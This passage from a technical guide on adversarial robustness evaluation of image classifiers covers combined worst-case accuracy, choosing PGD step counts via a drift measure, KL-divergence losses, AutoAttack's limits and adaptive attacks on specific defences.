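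In the detector's original evaluation, accuracy under PGD was 77%. That version of PGD did not normalise the gradients, which were very small, so by the argument in the theory section it would have moved slowly. The adapted attack restored the normalisation and doubled the number of steps.

### Counting the worst case for each image

A fairer comparison runs several losses on each model and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Let $c_a(x_n)$ be 1 if image $n$ is still classified correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The combined robust accuracy on $N$ images is

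$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{a}\, c_a(x_n)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting combined robust accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if no attack breaks it, over the lowest average for any single attack. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly. Loss A breaks 250 of them, leaving 600 correct, or 60%. Loss B breaks 270, leaving 580, or 58%. If the two groups share 230 images, the losses together break 250 + 270 − 230 = 290 images, leaving 560 correct, so the combined robust accuracy is 56%.

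A second model also starts with 850 correct images. Loss A breaks 290 of them, and loss B breaks 260 of the same 290.

| | Loss A | Loss B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Second model | 56% | 59% | 56% |

The first model looks better under loss A and the second under loss B, but the combined figures are equal. Every image that an attack breaks is a proven error, so the lower figure is the better estimate for both models.

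Combining attacks often lowers the measured robust accuracy only slightly. On 19 of Croce and Hein's 25 networks, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack was at most 0.3 points below that under its best single component. But on one network it was 2.17 points lower, which is more than the gap between many competing defences.

The comparison is fair only if both models face the same attacks with similar effort, because each added attack can lower the result but never raise it. When a classifier has random components, a lucky run can look like a successful attack, so Croce and Hein choose, for each image, the attack that does best on average over five runs.

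An evaluator should publish the result for each loss next to the combined result, so that readers can see which losses failed. Carlini and colleagues also ask for all attack settings, the code and the trained model. For a loss that uses softmax, the reported settings should include the logit scale and the number format.

### How many steps to run

A good loss can still give a misleading result if the attack stops too early. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 and then 200 PGD steps, keeping the $\ell_2$ perturbation limit at 0.25. Of the images that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attack, 60.1% were still classified correctly after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. For another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, this percentage fell by only 2.0 points between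 10 and 200 steps.

The survival rate after 10 steps was no help in predicting which networks would lose most later, with a rank correlation of −0.006. Huang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.811 from a quantity they call drift:

$$\rho = \frac{D_{\mathrm{PGD}} - D_{\mathrm{one}}}{L}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{one}}$ are the amounts by which PGD and a single large step reduce the true class's lead over the clean image's runner-up class. $L$ is the reduction that the gradient at the clean image predicts for the single step. For example, if $L = 2$, $D_{\mathrm{one}} = 1.5$ and ten PGD steps give $D_{\mathrm{PGD}} = 3.5$, then the drift is 1. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies all three amounts by 10 and leaves the drift unchanged.

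High drift means that PGD kept finding better directions after the first step, so more steps are likely to help. In this study, 17 networks lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 networks, the 11 with the highest median drift would all be among those 17, while choosing by survival rate would find only 5 of them. Being selective is useful because the long attacks took 41.03 GPU-hours, compared with 2.15 for the full set of short ones.

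Drift does not detect saturation, because Huang and colleagues exclude images with a zero gradient. Their networks are general-purpose image encoders, so the number of steps may matter less for adversarially trained classifiers. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simpler check that works for any network: double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds on more images.

A flat loss curve at the end of an attack is weaker evidence that the attack was strong enough. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Two of the networks were trained adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average final losses differed by only 0.052, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness.

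However, this comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where similar losses are unsurprising because the robust accuracies were much closer, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The gradient directions support the conclusion better, because they show that a stable direction is not a measure of robustness. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second, but the second was more robust at both budgets.

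Durgule found that the step at which each image was first misclassified separated the networks more clearly. For each loss, an evaluator can plot the number of misclassified images against the number of steps. If the loss keeps rising but this number stops growing, the attack may be maximising something that does not lead to errors.

### When to use a KL-divergence loss

A KL-divergence loss is reasonable when there are no labels, or when the evaluation tests whether small input changes leave the output probabilities nearly the same. In such a test, a large change in the probabilities counts as a failure even if the predicted class stays the same.

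An evaluator without labels can treat the clean prediction as the label and use cross-entropy or a margin loss, so missing labels alone are not a strong reason to choose KL. Xie and colleagues did this for their million unlabelled photographs and called the result relative robustness. Unlike KL, the margin loss on the clean prediction does not reward the attack for making that prediction more confident.

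Any attack that tries to change the clean prediction can correct an existing mistake. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a published defence whose evaluation used predicted labels instead of true ones. On some misclassified images, the attack changed the prediction to the correct class, which inflated the defence's robust accuracy. Using the true labels reduced that accuracy drastically. When labels are available, the evaluator should count initially misclassified images as errors and attack only the rest.

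A report on a KL attack should include:

- The formula, with the clean and perturbed outputs marked, because papers and software differ in their order.
- The distribution and size of the starting noise, the number of starts and the results for individual starts. A single start can send the attack away from the class boundary.
- The confidence on clean images and the logit scale during the attack, because a KL attack can fail at either extreme of confidence.
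- What counts as success, which may be a changed prediction or a KL divergence above a stated threshold.
- The result of a label-based or margin attack with the same perturbation budget, number of steps and number of starts. If this attack breaks images that the KL attack missed, the KL result is too high an estimate of robust accuracy.

KL values also need careful interpretation when models differ in confidence, because changing the logit scale changes the divergence without moving the class boundaries. That difference matters only to someone who relies on the probabilities.

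### Whether AutoAttack makes the choice unnecessary

AutoAttack combines several losses with a gradient-free attack and counts the worst case for each image. Croce and Hein designed it to run without tuning because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had evaluated their defences badly. For a conventional network with ten or more classes, it therefore makes sense to use AutoAttack instead of searching for one ideal loss. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks, which usually lowered accuracy only slightly further than AutoAttack did. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack also warns about problems such as zero gradients, and RobustBench flags models on which Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks.

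Researchers still have to make choices, partly because attacks can take a lot of computation. With the settings in Croce and Hein's paper, an image that survives every attack needs 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries. Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model did. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, partly to save computation. The paper argues that FAB was much less effective on the models it tested and that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early.

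Both assumptions may hold for those models, but they don't hold for every network. FAB was the strongest of the four components on five of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and ViT-B/16 lost most of its apparent robustness after the tenth PGD step. An evaluator who shortens AutoAttack can also run the full version on a random subset of the images and compare the results for each image. The report should list the changes, since the name AutoAttack no longer identifies the test.

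The DLR loss does not work on two-class tasks, so the evaluator has to replace it, for instance with the margin loss that exposed the failures on ballot marks. Running AutoAttack's PGD with only the cross-entropy loss would leave out the loss least affected by saturation.

New defences are the hardest case, because they may break an assumption that all four attacks share. A network protected by k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, has a very jagged loss surface. AutoAttack left one such network with 18.50% accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests. Pintor and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% on 100 images, at nearly the same budget, by averaging the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The networks and test images may differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but averaging addresses the jagged loss surface in a way that changing the loss does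 not.

Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of nine sources on adversarial robustness, describes reliable evaluation as still contested and evolving. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) urges designers of defences to try as hard as they can to cover every possible attack strategy. The defence it examines had gradients that looked meaningful to people but very little robustness.

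In practice, this means designing an attack for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* first examines each defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail, then builds attacks to test those ideas. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it, a step with no usable derivative, combined with an output layer that also blocks gradients. Adversarial examples made without these components left accuracy at 51% with cross-entropy and 70% with DLR. When the attack used approximate gradients for both components, accuracy fell to 1%.
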